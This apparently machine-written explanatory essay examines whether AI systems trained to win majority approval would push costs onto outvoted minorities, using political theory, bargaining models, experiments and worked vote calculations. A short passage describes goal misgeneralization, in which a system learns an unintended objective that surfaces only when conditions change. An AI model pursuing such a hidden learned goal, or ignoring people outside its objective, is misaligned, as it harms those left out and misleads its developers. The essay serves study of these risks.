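# AI systems that seek majority approval and the costs they put on outvoted minorities

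## What does it mean for a system to aim at majority approval?

Under majority rule, the option that more than half of the voters support binds everyone, including those who voted against it. An AI system aims at majority approval when its developers have trained it to produce proposals that most people will vote for or prefer, or when it searches for such proposals itself. It needs support from only some of the people its proposals affect. Whether it will therefore burden the rest is a question for political theory as much as for computer science, and political theorists were studying it long before computers existed.

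The question arises for several kinds of system. Some learn from votes to design policies. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained a system to divide the proceeds of an investment game in whatever way most players would vote for. Developers train chatbots on pooled preferences, merging many people's judgements about which answers are better into one training signal. Tools that draft group statements, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas machine, take in members' opinions and produce a text that the members are likely to endorse. A party can also set map-drawing software to look for electoral districts that turn the party's votes into a majority of seats.

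### Objectives, search and reward

An objective is the quantity that developers build or train a system to maximize, such as the number of votes a proposal wins. An optimizer is a system that searches for whatever scores highest on an objective. For example, a chess program that searches the possible moves and plays the one with the best evaluation is an optimizer.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) also requires an optimizer to run the search internally, against an objective that it represents explicitly, so good results alone do not make something an optimizer. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. Its designer searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water. Many AI systems resemble the cap, in that a training procedure searched for them and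 the resulting system may simply respond to its inputs.

Whether the search took place inside the system or in the training that shaped it matters little to the people who bear the costs of a policy, but it matters a good deal for predicting what the system will do in new circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach the doors of a maze, where every door in training is red. The agent may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. A system that designs policies could go wrong in the same way. If voters on low incomes decided every election in its training, winning the vote and pleasing those voters would earn the same reward, and the developers would not find out which goal it had learned until the electorate changed.

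In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, the model produces an output and the training procedure scores it. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, as the variety in which human preferences determine the reward. The reward only has to be a number, not something the model enjoys. If that number is a count of votes, a plan that ruins someone who would vote against it anyway scores the same as a plan that leaves that person comfortable, as long as nobody else's vote changes.

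### Majorities and the five-voter budget

Whether a proposal has the support of "more than half" depends on who is counted. *Majority Rule* (2014), an article in the journal *Philosophy Compass*, gives the example of a body with 100 eligible voters and a quorum, or minimum attendance, of 51. If only 51 attend, 26 of them can pass a proposal that most of the 100 may oppose. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill described a similar problem in parliaments in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). If every member wins a seat narrowly and parliament then passes a law narrowly, the members who voted for the law may have been chosen by little more than a quarter of the electors. Children and others without a vote are not counted at all.

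A minimal winning coalition is a group that can win a vote but would lose it if any one member left. Among five people with one vote each, any three form such a coalition, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions. A group of four also wins, but it is not minimal because it would still win if one member left.

In the five-voter budget example, an optimizer must divide 100 units of money among five voters. Its plan goes to a vote against a rival plan that gives each voter 20, and three votes win. Each voter knows both plans and votes for the one that gives him or her more. The rival plan uses all 100 units, so the optimizer can give one voter more than 20 only by giving another less. It could also give everyone 20, but then no voter would have a reason to prefer its plan.

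What the optimizer will do instead depends on the exact wording of its objective and on details the example leaves open, such as whether it is sure how the five will vote, whether they will vote again next year, and whether the total will shrink if some of them feel cheated and stop contributing to it.

### An old worry

James Madison wrote *The Federalist 10* in 1787 to argue for the proposed Constitution of the United States. He defined a faction as a group of citizens united by a passion or interest that conflicts with the rights of others or the good of the whole. Minority factions did not worry him much, because the majority can vote them down. But when a faction is the majority, popular government works in its favour. His plainest example was taxation, where any extra tax the majority puts on the minority is money "saved to their own pockets".

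Madison hoped that a republic's size would restrain such a majority, since he did not expect morals or religion to do so. He argued that a large republic contains so many interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress anyone, and that when it does, its members will have trouble discovering their strength and acting together. Software could weaken that last obstacle, because an optimizer with a good model of the voters can find a group of people whom one plan would please, even if they have never met, conspired or noticed that the plan harms others. Software's effect on the protection Madison saw in the variety of interests is harder to predict, because more variety also gives the optimizer more combinations to try.

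In *Democracy in America* (1835), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville asked where a person wronged by the majority in the United States could turn. He wrote that public opinion was the majority's opinion, the legislature obeyed the majority, the executive served it, and the jury was the majority hearing cases. He complained that the law had no sure barrier against abuses and that only custom and circumstance prevented them, though he did not claim that they were frequent.

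In 1859 Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that political thinkers generally counted "the tyranny of the majority" among the evils to guard against. Two years later he described cases in which a racial, religious or national majority would be unlikely to treat the rest justly, and one in which a poor majority puts an unfair share of taxation, or even all of it, on larger incomes and spends the proceeds on itself. Mill thought the long-run harm to the majority would not rule out such measures, because people act on what they suppose their interest to be. He was less worried about a tolerably well-ordered society, where selfish interests are divided. Some people there stand to gain from the just outcome, and the few who care about justice for its own sake can tip the balance towards them. This safeguard fails where a single class or sect is large enough to win alone.

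### Who the minority is

Arguments about majority rule often switch between different meanings of "minority". In the most basic sense, it means the outvoted group, whoever is on the losing side of a given vote. Every contested vote produces such a group, and a standard defence of majority rule assumes that its membership keeps changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Democracy* reports the Rae-Taylor theorem, which holds that majority rule gives everyone the best expected result in a choice between two options if each person is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, if five voters choose by tossing coins, each voter wins whenever at least two of the other four agree with them. This happens 11 times in 16, so each can expect to be on the winning side more than two thirds of the time.

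A persistent minority is a group that keeps losing votes because the same division recurs. *What is Democracy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, describes a society split 60/40 into two factions that always vote as blocs against each other. The smaller faction loses every vote, and the coin-tossing argument does not apply to its members. The post concludes that such a society is an oligarchy with a very large ruling class. Some groups cannot escape this position even by persuasion. Tocqueville's example was an aristocracy, which could win over the majority only by giving up the privileges in dispute and thus ceasing to be an aristocracy. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that equal votes do not give members of a persistent minority equal power, so democratic equality sometimes requires formally unequal arrangements such as federalism.

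Lawyers and constitution-writers often use "minority" in another sense, to mean a group that the law singles out for protection, usually by ethnicity, language or religion. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, distinguishes safeguards for such groups from bills of rights, which protect individuals, and from supermajority rules, which protect the interests of whichever side has fewer votes in the legislature. It adds that some checks on majorities protect armies and monarchies, which are minorities only in the numerical sense.

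These groups overlap only partly. A legally protected linguistic community may belong to every governing coalition, while tenants in a town of homeowners may lose every vote on housing and have no special legal status. An optimizer that counts votes does not directly use legal status, so the outvoted and the persistently outvoted are the first groups to examine. The law matters where it limits the plans the optimizer may propose.

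### What it means to sacrifice a group

A minority is not sacrificed merely by losing a vote. Mill accepted that a deliberating body must overrule its minority, and objected only to "blotting out the smaller number altogether". A majority that goes beyond outvoting a group can ignore it, take from it to give to others, or harm it for the sake of harming it.

Tocqueville described a case in which the majority harmed a minority by ignoring it. Reformers had roused the American public to build model prisons, but while these were going up, the public forgot the many offenders still held in the old ones. Discipline lapsed, and conditions in the old prisons, close to the new ones, came to remind him of medieval dungeons. Nobody profited from these prisoners' misery, whereas the majority does profit when it takes from a minority, as in Madison's tax example. Harm for its own sake falls under what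 Madison called passion. He thought people were so prone to mutual hatred that trivial differences were enough to set them against each other.

In the five-voter budget, the 20 units each voter gets under the rival plan serve as a baseline for distinguishing between taking from a voter, harming a voter for its own sake, and ignoring a voter. A plan takes from a voter if it gives that voter less than 20 and the missing units go to other people. If the optimizer threw units away, so that one voter fell below 20 and nobody else gained, that would be harm for its own sake. Now suppose that one voter falls ill and needs 30 to live as well as before. A plan that still gives this voter 20, because the objective doesn't include illness, has ignored the voter without taking anything.

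A system that aims at majority approval has an incentive to take from a minority, because it can use what it takes to win votes from others. It has no incentive to hurt a group just to make it suffer unless voters want that. If enough of them do, the group's suffering wins votes, and the system will respond to that preference as it would to any other. Ignoring a group requires no incentive, because the system disregards by default whatever its objective leaves out.

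Outvoted people also bear costs for reasons unrelated to the vote. A tax on high incomes falls on the rich because they can pay it, and a fine for pollution falls on polluters because they pollute. Many people would call both just. Showing that the losers of a vote came off worse is therefore not enough to show that the pursuit of a majority caused it. A test of whether the objective itself pushes costs onto people whose votes are not needed has to change whether a person's vote is needed and hold everything else fixed. One could compare two people with the same needs, means and contributions when the winning plan depends on only one of their votes. One could also raise the number of votes required from three to four and see whether the costs shift. Changing the threshold is the cleaner test, because an optimizer chooses whose votes to seek and may choose people who differ in other ways.

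## Do coalitions that seek a majority stop at the smallest one?

The American political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that politicians collect enough partners to win and no more, because every extra partner wants a share of the winnings. *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe* (Improta, 2023) quotes two versions of this "size principle". The strict version covers idealized games in which one player's gain is always another's loss, players can make side payments, and everyone is rational and perfectly informed. In such games, only minimal winning coalitions form. The looser version covers real politics, where Riker expected people to form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger".

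In the five-voter budget, suppose four voters have agreed to split the 100 units evenly, at 25 each. Any three of them can drop the fourth, still win the vote, and take about 33 each. The coalition stops shrinking at three, because if two of those voters dropped the third, they would have only two votes and lose.

The argument depends on Riker's conditions, any of which can fail. The prize has to be fixed. If the fourth voter's cooperation raised the budget from 100 to 140, the other three would do better to keep that voter, since a quarter of 140 is 35 and a third of 100 is about 33. Partners must be able to make side payments, meaning transfers among themselves, so that the remaining three can divide what the fourth gives up. A clean-air law that suits four voters leaves nothing to divide, so three of them would gain nothing by dropping the fourth. The players must also know how everyone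 will vote. A proposer who suspects that one of three supporters might desert has a reason to pay for a fourth.

Riker was arguing against the economist Anthony Downs, whose *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) treats parties as vote maximizers that keep courting voters after they have secured a majority. Riker objected that winning votes takes resources, and that a politician who wants to win has no reason to seek more votes than winning requires. An AI proposer gains nothing from holding office, so whether it seeks only a majority or as many votes as possible depends on what its developers reward.

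When votes come in blocs of different sizes, the "smallest" coalition can mean the one with the fewest members or the one with the fewest votes. In a parliament of 100 seats with parties of 40, 26, 25, 5 and 4, any two of the three large parties have a majority, and each such pair is a minimal winning coalition. If partners divide ministries in proportion to their seats, the party with 26 seats gets 39% of them in a coalition with the largest party and 51% in a coalition with the 25-seat party. The 25-seat party also gets a larger share with the 26-seat party than with the largest. These two parties therefore form a coalition with 51 seats, and the largest party is in the outvoted group.

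### Bargaining over a fixed budget

The size principle addresses how many people win, but not how they divide the prize or who makes the offer. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Baron and Ferejohn (1989) built a model with explicit rules for proposals and voting. A committee has a fixed sum to divide. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and everyone votes on it immediately. If a majority agrees, the game ends. If not, a proposer is again chosen at random, possibly the same one, and the process repeats until a proposal passes. Members may value a share less if it arrives later. Economists express this with a discount factor, the value now of a unit that arrives one round later, which is 1 for perfectly patient voters.

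In *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey, the economist Marina Agranov notes that when a committee is large and patient enough, any division can be an equilibrium, an outcome from which no member gains by deviating alone. This makes it hard to predict which division members will choose. Researchers usually address this by considering only "stationary" strategies, in which members behave the same way in each round whatever happened earlier. With that restriction and identical voters, there is only one answer.

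If the current proposal fails, all five voters have the same chance of making the next one and the same chance of being included in someone else's. Nothing is lost through delay, so their expected shares add up to 100 and each voter expects 20. A voter therefore accepts an offer of 20 or more, since it is at least as good as waiting, and refuses anything less. The model assumes that a voter who is indifferent accepts.

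The proposer already has their own vote and needs two more, so they offer 20 to each of two others, keep 60, and give the remaining two voters nothing. Adding a third partner would take another 20 from the proposer's share without changing the result. The proposer has no reason to hold out, because a failed proposal would be worth only 20 to them. The first proposal therefore passes by three votes to two.

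Voters were right to expect 20. Before the draw, each voter has a one-in-five chance of proposing and getting 60, a two-in-five chance of being the proposer's partner and getting 20, and a two-in-five chance of getting nothing. The expected amount is 12 + 8 + 0 = 20.

More generally, if a committee of *n* members needs *q* votes and the discount factor is δ, each partner receives δ/*n* of the prize and the proposer keeps 1 − (*q* − 1)δ/*n*. With a discount factor of 0.8, each partner would accept 16 because impatient members settle for less, and the proposer would keep 68. If members were patient but the rules required four votes, the proposer would need three partners, keep 40, and leave out one person instead of two.

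The two partners each get 20, the same as under an equal division, so they gain nothing from excluding the others. The proposer gets all 40 units that the outvoted pair lose. The partners still vote for the plan because, if they refuse, they might be among the excluded next time. What a voter can expect from refusing depends here on their own prospects in another round, rather than on a rival plan as in the original five-voter budget.

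When voters are identical, chance decides who is left out. When they differ, a proposer seeks the votes of those who would get the least if the proposal failed. It can be surprisingly hard to work out who they are. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, give an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol take turns, in that order, proposing how to divide 100 units. A proposal needs two of the three votes to pass. If all three proposals fail, Alice gets 20, Bob 30 and Carol 50. Carol ends up with almost nothing, even though she would get the most if every proposal failed. This follows from working backwards from the third round, where Carol would offer Alice 20, because Bob would want 30, and keep 80. Bob knows this in the second round, so he too would offer Alice 20 and keep 80, leaving Carol with nothing. In the first round,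 Carol therefore expects nothing if Alice's proposal fails, so Alice can win her vote with a token amount and keep almost everything.

Bob, whom Alice shuts out in this example, had an excellent position in the next round. In this kind of model, a voter in a weak position joins the coalition on poor terms, while a voter in a strong position is left out because they would have to be offered too much. A majority-seeker therefore doesn't always pick on the weakest voter, although this depends on there being another round in which the strong voter could have done well.

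### Heads and stakes

Everything so far concerned a fixed sum, where one voter's loss is another's gain. Majorities can also approve plans that make the group as a whole poorer. Suppose a project would give three voters 10 units each and take 20 from each of the other two. It passes by three votes to two, although the winners gain 30 units and the losers lose 40, leaving the group 10 units worse off. This can happen because votes don't reflect the size of each person's gain or loss, so a loss of 20 counts no more than a gain of 10.

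If voters could pay one another, the project would probably fail. The two losers would together pay up to 40 to stop it, and any one of the three supporters should switch sides for a little over 10. But the majority could then do better by proposing to skip the project, take 20 directly from each of the two losers, and split the 40 at about 13 each. Side payments can therefore prevent the waste while the majority still takes the minority's money. Waste is most likely where a majority cannot take that money directly, for example because the law forbids a tax on two named residents but allows a road past their houses.

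The losses may not even out even if the winners change. Suppose five such projects pass in a row, each with a different trio of winners, and every voter wins three times and loses twice. Each voter gains 30 in total and loses 40. Although a majority supported every project, all five voters end up 10 units worse off than if they had rejected them all.

### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have had students play Baron and Ferejohn's game for real money since the 1990s. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) analysed the data from all the majority-rule experiments through 2018. Minimal winning coalitions were the most common outcome. Proposers demanded more for themselves than they gave to others, and most groups agreed without delay. Players who had more experience or could talk to each other came closer to the model's predictions. The evidence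 for stationary strategies was weaker, because players retaliated against failed proposers and the people who had supported them. A proposer who expects retaliation may ask for less.

The rules of the vote affect the size of the coalition. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, compared a closed rule, under which the committee votes on a proposal as it stands, with an open rule, under which another member may amend it first. Coalitions moved towards the minimal winning size under the closed rule, while the open rule led to longer delays and more equal divisions. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, these five-member committees often formed a larger coalition than necessary when amendments were possible, even though the experimenters had set the game's parameters so that a self-interested proposer should never form one. Under both rules, proposers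 kept much less than the model allows, even after many games.

Almost every experiment of this type has produced that last result. The voting data suggest that voters compare an offer with what they could expect from refusing it, rather than rejecting stingy offers on principle. Guillaume Frechette and Emanuel Vespa varied the cost of delay, which changed the amount each player could expect from refusing. About 90% of votes fitted the rule of accepting any share at least as large as that amount.

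Conversation makes things worse for the people left out when it is private. In an experiment by Agranov and Chloe Tergiman, members of five-person committees could message any of the others before the proposal. The non-proposers began to underbid each other by telling the proposer how little they would accept, and the proposer chose the two who asked for the least. The vast majority of approved divisions then had minimal winning coalitions, and the proposers' shares went up. An AI system that privately asked each voter what they would settle for would collect the same kind of bids.

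Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg tested whether majority rule itself causes the exclusion by varying the number of votes required in three-person committees. When two votes were enough, most committees formed coalitions of two. When all three had to agree, nobody could be left out, and the committees took longer to reach a deal. The lack of exclusion under unanimity is unsurprising, but the comparison ties the exclusion to the voting rule rather than to a general wish to leave someone with nothing.

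Coalitions stop at the smallest majority less often when the same committee keeps meeting. David Baron, Renee Bowen and Salvatore Nunnari studied three-member committees in which each agreed division stayed in force until a majority replaced it. Without any communication, most outcomes gave something to all three members, and fewer than a third were minimal winning coalitions. Private chat raised that fraction to nearly half. Public chat practically eliminated such coalitions, because it was hard to propose excluding a member who could read the proposal.

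Agranov, Christopher Cotton and Tergiman found that the route to power matters too. In one version of their repeated game a proposer could stay in charge for as long as a majority wanted it. Slightly more than half of the coalitions there were minimal winning, and proposers held on for long stretches. In the other version chance picked a new proposer each round, and most outcomes were equal splits among everyone. On the stationary strategies used to solve the one-off game, the two versions should have had the same results. (Whether people outside a majority can count on getting into a later one is the subject of "Do the losers of one vote win the next?")

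Riker's condition of a fixed prize can fail in the laboratory as well. In experiments by Andrzej Baranski, players chose how much of their own money to put into a joint fund, which the experimenter doubled, and then bargained over the fund by majority vote. A selfish player should contribute nothing, because a coalition could take the whole fund. Yet contributions rose with experience, many agreements included everyone, and players received shares in proportion to what they had put in. When players bargained before contributing, the fund shrank to nothing. People seem to treat earned money differently from money the experimenter hands out, and most of what governments divide is earned money.

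### Dividing a loss

A vote may also decide who bears a loss, such as a tax increase, a waste dump or a cut in emissions. *Multilateral Bargaining over the Division of Losses* (Kim and Lim, 2019) shows that dividing a loss differs from dividing a gain in more than sign. A proposer dividing a gain keeps whatever the partners don't get, and so wants to give them as little as possible. When the group divides a loss, the best a proposer can do is bear none of it. After that, the proposer has no selfish reason to care how the loss falls on the others, as long as enough of them vote yes.

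Many outcomes are therefore stable. In the most equal one for five patient voters, the proposer bears none of the loss, two partners bear a fifth each, and the other two voters bear three tenths each. In the least equal one, a single voter bears the entire loss.

Kim and Lim ran the game with 271 students in Hong Kong. Each player began a round of bargaining with 400 tokens. A group of five then had to divide a loss of 250 tokens, which grew by 20% every time a proposal failed. The groups changed after each agreement, and the players could not communicate. By the last five agreements, about a third of the approved plans in five-person majority groups put nearly all of the loss on one member, and the rest split it between two. In three-person groups, one member usually bore almost all of it. Nearly every majority group agreed on the first proposal. When Kim and Lim required unanimity instead,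 proposers took on part of the loss themselves, so the concentration of the burden again varied with the number of votes needed.

In the five-person majority groups, about four out of five members voted yes, so many of these coalitions were larger than minimal, contrary to Riker's principle. Kim and Lim suggest that proposers wanted spare votes in case somebody made a mistake. A larger majority does not necessarily protect the minority, because proposers can get the most votes by putting the loss on the fewest people. A plan that costs one person 250 tokens leaves four others content to vote for it, while a plan that costs two people 125 each leaves only three. An oversized majority may therefore mean that the proposer was generous, or that the proposer put the whole loss on a very small group.

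The players in this experiment could not leave. If they could have, they would have left before the vote, because taking part meant an expected loss. Kim and Lim remark that citizens are often in a similar position with taxes.

### Why harder bargaining leads to more equal deals

In the game with Alice, Bob and Carol, finding the best proposal takes three steps of backward reasoning, which most people are not good at. Agranov and colleagues tested what happens as the reasoning gets longer. They had three-person groups of students at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine divide a prize by majority vote in games of one, two or three rounds.

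The players were clearly willing to exploit someone when they could see how, and in the one-round game the weak partner was easy to identify. If the proposal failed, one of the two other players would get 5% of the prize and the other 90%. At Caltech, 86% of proposals were for a minimal winning coalition. Every one of these included the weak partner, and the proposer asked for 77% on average. UCI students behaved similarly but less consistently.

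Equal splits became more common as the games got longer. Agranov and colleagues counted the agreements in which every coalition member got the same share, whether the coalition had two members or all three. Such agreements rose from 13% in the one-round game to 81% in the three-round game at UCI, and from 22% to 52% at Caltech. In theory, the proposer should have been able to take virtually everything in both games.

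A small calculation helps to explain the result. Suppose a proposer thinks the minimum a partner will accept is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. An offer of *x* then has an *x*% chance of success and leaves the proposer with 100 − *x* if it is accepted. If the proposer expects nothing after a rejection, the best offer is 50, which maximizes *x*(100 − *x*). A proposer who expects 20 after a rejection should offer 40. Both proposers share because they don't know how strong their position is, or whether the other person knows, even though neither cares about fairness.

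In the simplest games, there was no sign that a proposal's fairness affected people's votes once their own share was taken into account. In the three-round games, fairness did affect votes at both universities. Given how people voted, an equal split within the coalition was close to the best a proposer could do.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to an AI proposer. Caltech students, who score higher in mathematics on average, drifted towards equality less than UCI students did, which suggests that a proposer able to solve the whole game would be even less generous. But such a proposer would still need the votes of people who can't solve it and who fall back on fairness. The equal splits were also often between only two of the three people. In the three-round games in which the first proposer knew that someone else would propose next, 52% of proposals at UCI and 77% at Caltech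 still gave the third person next to nothing.

### The record of real cabinets

Coalition governments are the obvious place to test Riker outside the laboratory. The parties in a cabinet share out a limited number of ministries, and in most parliamentary systems they need a majority of seats to be safe. Improta classified 698 cabinets in 20 West European countries between 1945 and 2021:

| Type of cabinet | Share of all cabinets |
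|---|---|
| Oversized coalition (has at least one party it does not need) | 31% |
| Minimal winning coalition | 28.5% |
| One party with a majority of its own | 16.5% |
| One party without a majority | 13.4% |
| Several parties without a majority | 10.5% |

A party that wins a majority alone doesn't need a coalition. When single-party majority cabinets are excluded, minimal winning coalitions make up about 34% of the rest and oversized coalitions about 37%. The gap is small, and countries with short-lived governments have a large influence on it because every cabinet counts once, however briefly it lasted. France, Italy and Finland supply 205 of the 698 cabinets. These figures show that the minimal winning coalition is one common arrangement among several, but they are not enough to conclude that parties prefer oversized coalitions.

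The differences between countries are much larger than the overall gap. Close to 80% of cabinets in Austria and Germany were minimal winning coalitions, as were about 60% in Iceland and none of the 26 in Switzerland. Improta also found that oversized coalitions had a larger lead in the periods with the worst economic trouble, 1970 to 1989 and 2008 to 2021, perhaps because parties facing a crisis want to share the blame from voters.

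Minority governments are harder for Riker's theory to explain, since it implies that a coalition without a majority should lose. Herman and Pope (1973), in *Minority Governments in Western Democracies*, counted 74 of them among 207 post-war governments in twelve countries, excluding countries such as Britain and West Germany that had had none. Crombez (1994), in *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, considered only cases where no party held a majority. More than a third of the governments formed in those cases were minority governments and almost a fourth were oversized.

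Part of the puzzle disappears because the parties in a cabinet can differ from the coalition that passes its measures. A minority government survives because parties outside it vote for its measures or at least decline to bring it down. The coalition that passes a budget may then be exactly as large as it needs to be, even though only some of its members hold ministries. Conversely, a party with a seat in the cabinet may get little from its policies. Counts of ministers are therefore a rough guide to who wins and loses from a government's decisions, and an even rougher guide to what happens to citizens who voted for nobody in the cabinet.

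### Why take on partners nobody needs?

One explanation for larger coalitions is that members do not know whether they will be on the winning side. In *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (1979), the political scientist Barry Weingast tried to explain why American legislators so often passed bills with a project for nearly every district, a pattern he called universalism. Suppose that five districts each want a project that costs 5 and is worth 10 to them, and that all five share the costs equally. A minimal winning coalition builds three projects, so every district pays 3, the winners gain 7, and the losers lose 3. A legislator with a three-in-five chance of being among the winners expects to gain 3. If the legislature builds all five projects, every district pays 5 and gets 10, for a certain gain of 5. A legislator who has to choose between these two practices in advance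 should therefore choose universalism.

The argument works because each project is worth more than it costs. If the projects cost 12 each, a legislator would expect to lose 1.2 units under minimal winning coalitions and would certainly lose 2 under universalism. Including everybody protects districts from paying for other people's projects and getting none, but when projects cost more than they are worth, it also produces more of them. Universalism also depends on legislators not knowing who will win, because a proposer who already has a majority loses something by including the rest.

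Spare partners can also protect a coalition from its own members. In a minimal winning coalition, any party can bring down the government by leaving, so it can demand concessions for staying. With one party to spare, none of the unneeded partners can make that threat alone. Crombez modelled this with three parties and found that the type of government depends on the largest party's size and position. If that party is big and close to the political centre, the others have so little bargaining power that it can govern without giving them ministries. If it is somewhat weaker, it forms a minimal winning coalition. If it is small and far from the centre, it takes on an extra partner for protection. Crombez found support for this pattern in eleven countries.

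A rival with money is another reason to buy more than a bare majority. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, consider two buyers who compete in turn for legislators' votes. The first buyer wants a bill to pass, and the opponent sees the first buyer's payments before making counter-offers. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2008), in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty*, explain that the first buyer should therefore spend money only if the payments are large enough to deter any credible reply.

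Suppose there are five legislators with no views of their own, and the opponent will spend anything short of 30 units to kill the bill. Those whom the first buyer does not pay will vote against it for next to nothing. If the first buyer pays three legislators, the opponent has to win over just one of them, so each needs 30 to be safe. If the buyer pays all five, the opponent has to win over three, and 10 each is enough:

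| Legislators paid | Number the opponent must win over | Safe payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 60 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 50 |

The result that the smallest majority is the most expensive one depends on the legislators' leanings. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, worked out when the cheapest coalition is minimal and when it includes everybody, and corrected one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions. The result also depends on the opponent having the last word. In the five-voter budget, the rival plan gives each voter 20 whatever the optimizer proposes, so the optimizer faces no counter-offer and doesn't have this reason to pay a fourth voter.

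These explanations are all plausible, but it is easy to find a plausible explanation for an oversized coalition after the fact. In *The Formation of Oversized Coalitions in Parliamentary Democracies*, Volden and Carrubba (2004) tested five theories against each other on governments in 24 countries from 1955 to 1998. They found the most support for the idea that parties add partners when it is harder to keep a coalition's bargains together. For example, when parties agree to pass one another's bills in turn, the party whose bill passes first may stop supporting the others' bills. This was Volden and Carrubba's own theory, so an independent test would be useful.

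They found mixed support for a later version of Crombez's claim about small and extreme leading parties. They found no support for the suggestions that governments add parties to control the upper house as well, or because existing policy is extreme. Coalitions of neighbouring parties on the political spectrum, which may include a small middle party that the majority doesn't need, appeared in the data. But these coalitions did not seem to form for the reason the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1970, when he predicted that parties would join with their neighbours.

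### How far the principle holds

The size principle is wrong about governments more often than it is right. It does well at describing what happens when people divide a fixed sum in a single vote that they do not expect to repeat, particularly if they can make private deals and nobody can amend the proposal. Most of this difference comes from the conditions that Riker himself attached to the principle. A cabinet has to last, its parties want policies as well as ministries, they cannot be sure of one another, and some of what they divide will exist only if people outside the cabinet keep producing it.

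An AI system that divides a known budget in a single vote resembles a laboratory bargaining experiment more than the formation of a cabinet. Some of the reasons for including extra people would also weaken as its predictions improved. A proposer that can forecast votes accurately needs fewer spare ones, and it does not have to offer a partner half the prize just because it is unsure what the partner will accept. Even with accurate forecasts, a rival may make a counter-offer, the people left out may stop contributing, and voters may turn down a proposal that looks unfair to them. These risks can restrain even a very capable optimizer, but only if they affect something it is trying to maximize.

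## Does it matter whether the system counts votes or only wins?

In Riker's theory, politicians keep their coalitions small so that fewer people share the prize, but an AI system that proposes a policy may not need a share. Baron and Ferejohn's proposer kept 60 of the 100 units, whereas a system with no use for money would give those units to others.

Suppose people in the five-voter budget will vote for any plan that gives them more than 20 units, and the optimizer can predict this with certainty. It can give three voters 21 each and still have 37 units left, enough for 18.5 each for the other two. It can also give the three voters 33.3 each and the other two nothing. Both plans are certain to win, so they score the same if the developers reward only winning. Whether the outvoted pair lose 1.5 units each or 20 then depends on which plan the optimizer happens to find. The developers could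 protect the pair from the worse plan without losing any votes, since both plans get three.

The pair's position gets worse once votes are uncertain, because the 37 units could then make the three favoured voters more likely to vote yes. How much the system loses by leaving that money with the pair depends partly on what the developers reward. A win-chance objective rewards only the probability of getting a majority, so once a majority is certain, further votes add nothing. A vote-count objective rewards the expected number of votes (the sum of the voters' probabilities of voting yes), so extra votes count even when they aren't needed to win. Koster and colleagues used a vote-count objective. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, a survey of election models, calls these two aims "win motivation" and "vote motivation".

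### Solving the five-voter budget

Let a voter who would get *x* units back the optimizer's plan with probability

*x*ᵏ / (*x*ᵏ + 20ᵏ)

and let the five decide independently. A voter offered 20, the same as under the rival plan, is equally likely to vote either way. A voter offered nothing always votes no. The number *k* measures how sharply votes respond to money. An offer of 25 wins a voter's support 56% of the time if *k* is 1 and 75% of the time if *k* is 5.

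With *k* at 5, a voter who gets 33.3 votes yes with probability 0.93. If three voters get that much and the others get nothing, all three must vote yes for the plan to pass, and the chance of that is 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.80. If four voters get 25 each, each is less reliable, but the plan survives one defection. The same calculation for other values of *k* gives these results:

| Plan | Chance of winning, *k* = 1 | Expected votes, *k* = 1 | Chance of winning, *k* = 3 | Expected votes, *k* = 3 | Chance of winning, *k* = 5 | Expected votes, *k* = 5 |
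|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 to three voters | 0.24 | 1.88 | 0.56 | 2.47 | 0.80 | 2.78 |
| 25 to four voters | 0.40 | 2.22 | 0.58 | 2.65 | 0.74 | 3.01 |
| 20 to all five | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

These numbers come from the formula, not from an experiment, and they compare only three splits. When votes respond weakly, equality is the best of the three under either objective. At *k* = 3, both objectives favour paying four voters and leaving one with nothing. They disagree at *k* = 5, where the win-chance objective favours paying three voters and the vote-count objective still favours paying four. In this example, counting votes therefore spares one person, but the fifth voter is left with nothing under either objective.

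The mild plan, which gives three voters 21 units each and the other two 18.5, was sure to win when votes were certain. At *k* = 5 it has slightly less than a 50% chance, because one extra unit is too little to make three people reliable supporters, and the two who lose 1.5 units each are still fairly likely to vote no.

Exclusion also tends to be all or nothing. Suppose the optimizer starts from equality at *k* = 5, takes 4 units from one voter, and shares them among the other four. Expected votes fall slightly, from 2.50 to 2.49. They rise to 2.54 if it takes 8 units instead, and to 3.01 if it takes all 20. Losing the first few units makes that voter much less likely to vote yes, but once the voter is almost sure to vote no, taking the rest loses almost no further support. A system that started from equality and made only small improvements would therefore stay there, but one that searched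 more widely would find the plan that takes everything from one voter.

### What the system knows about the voters

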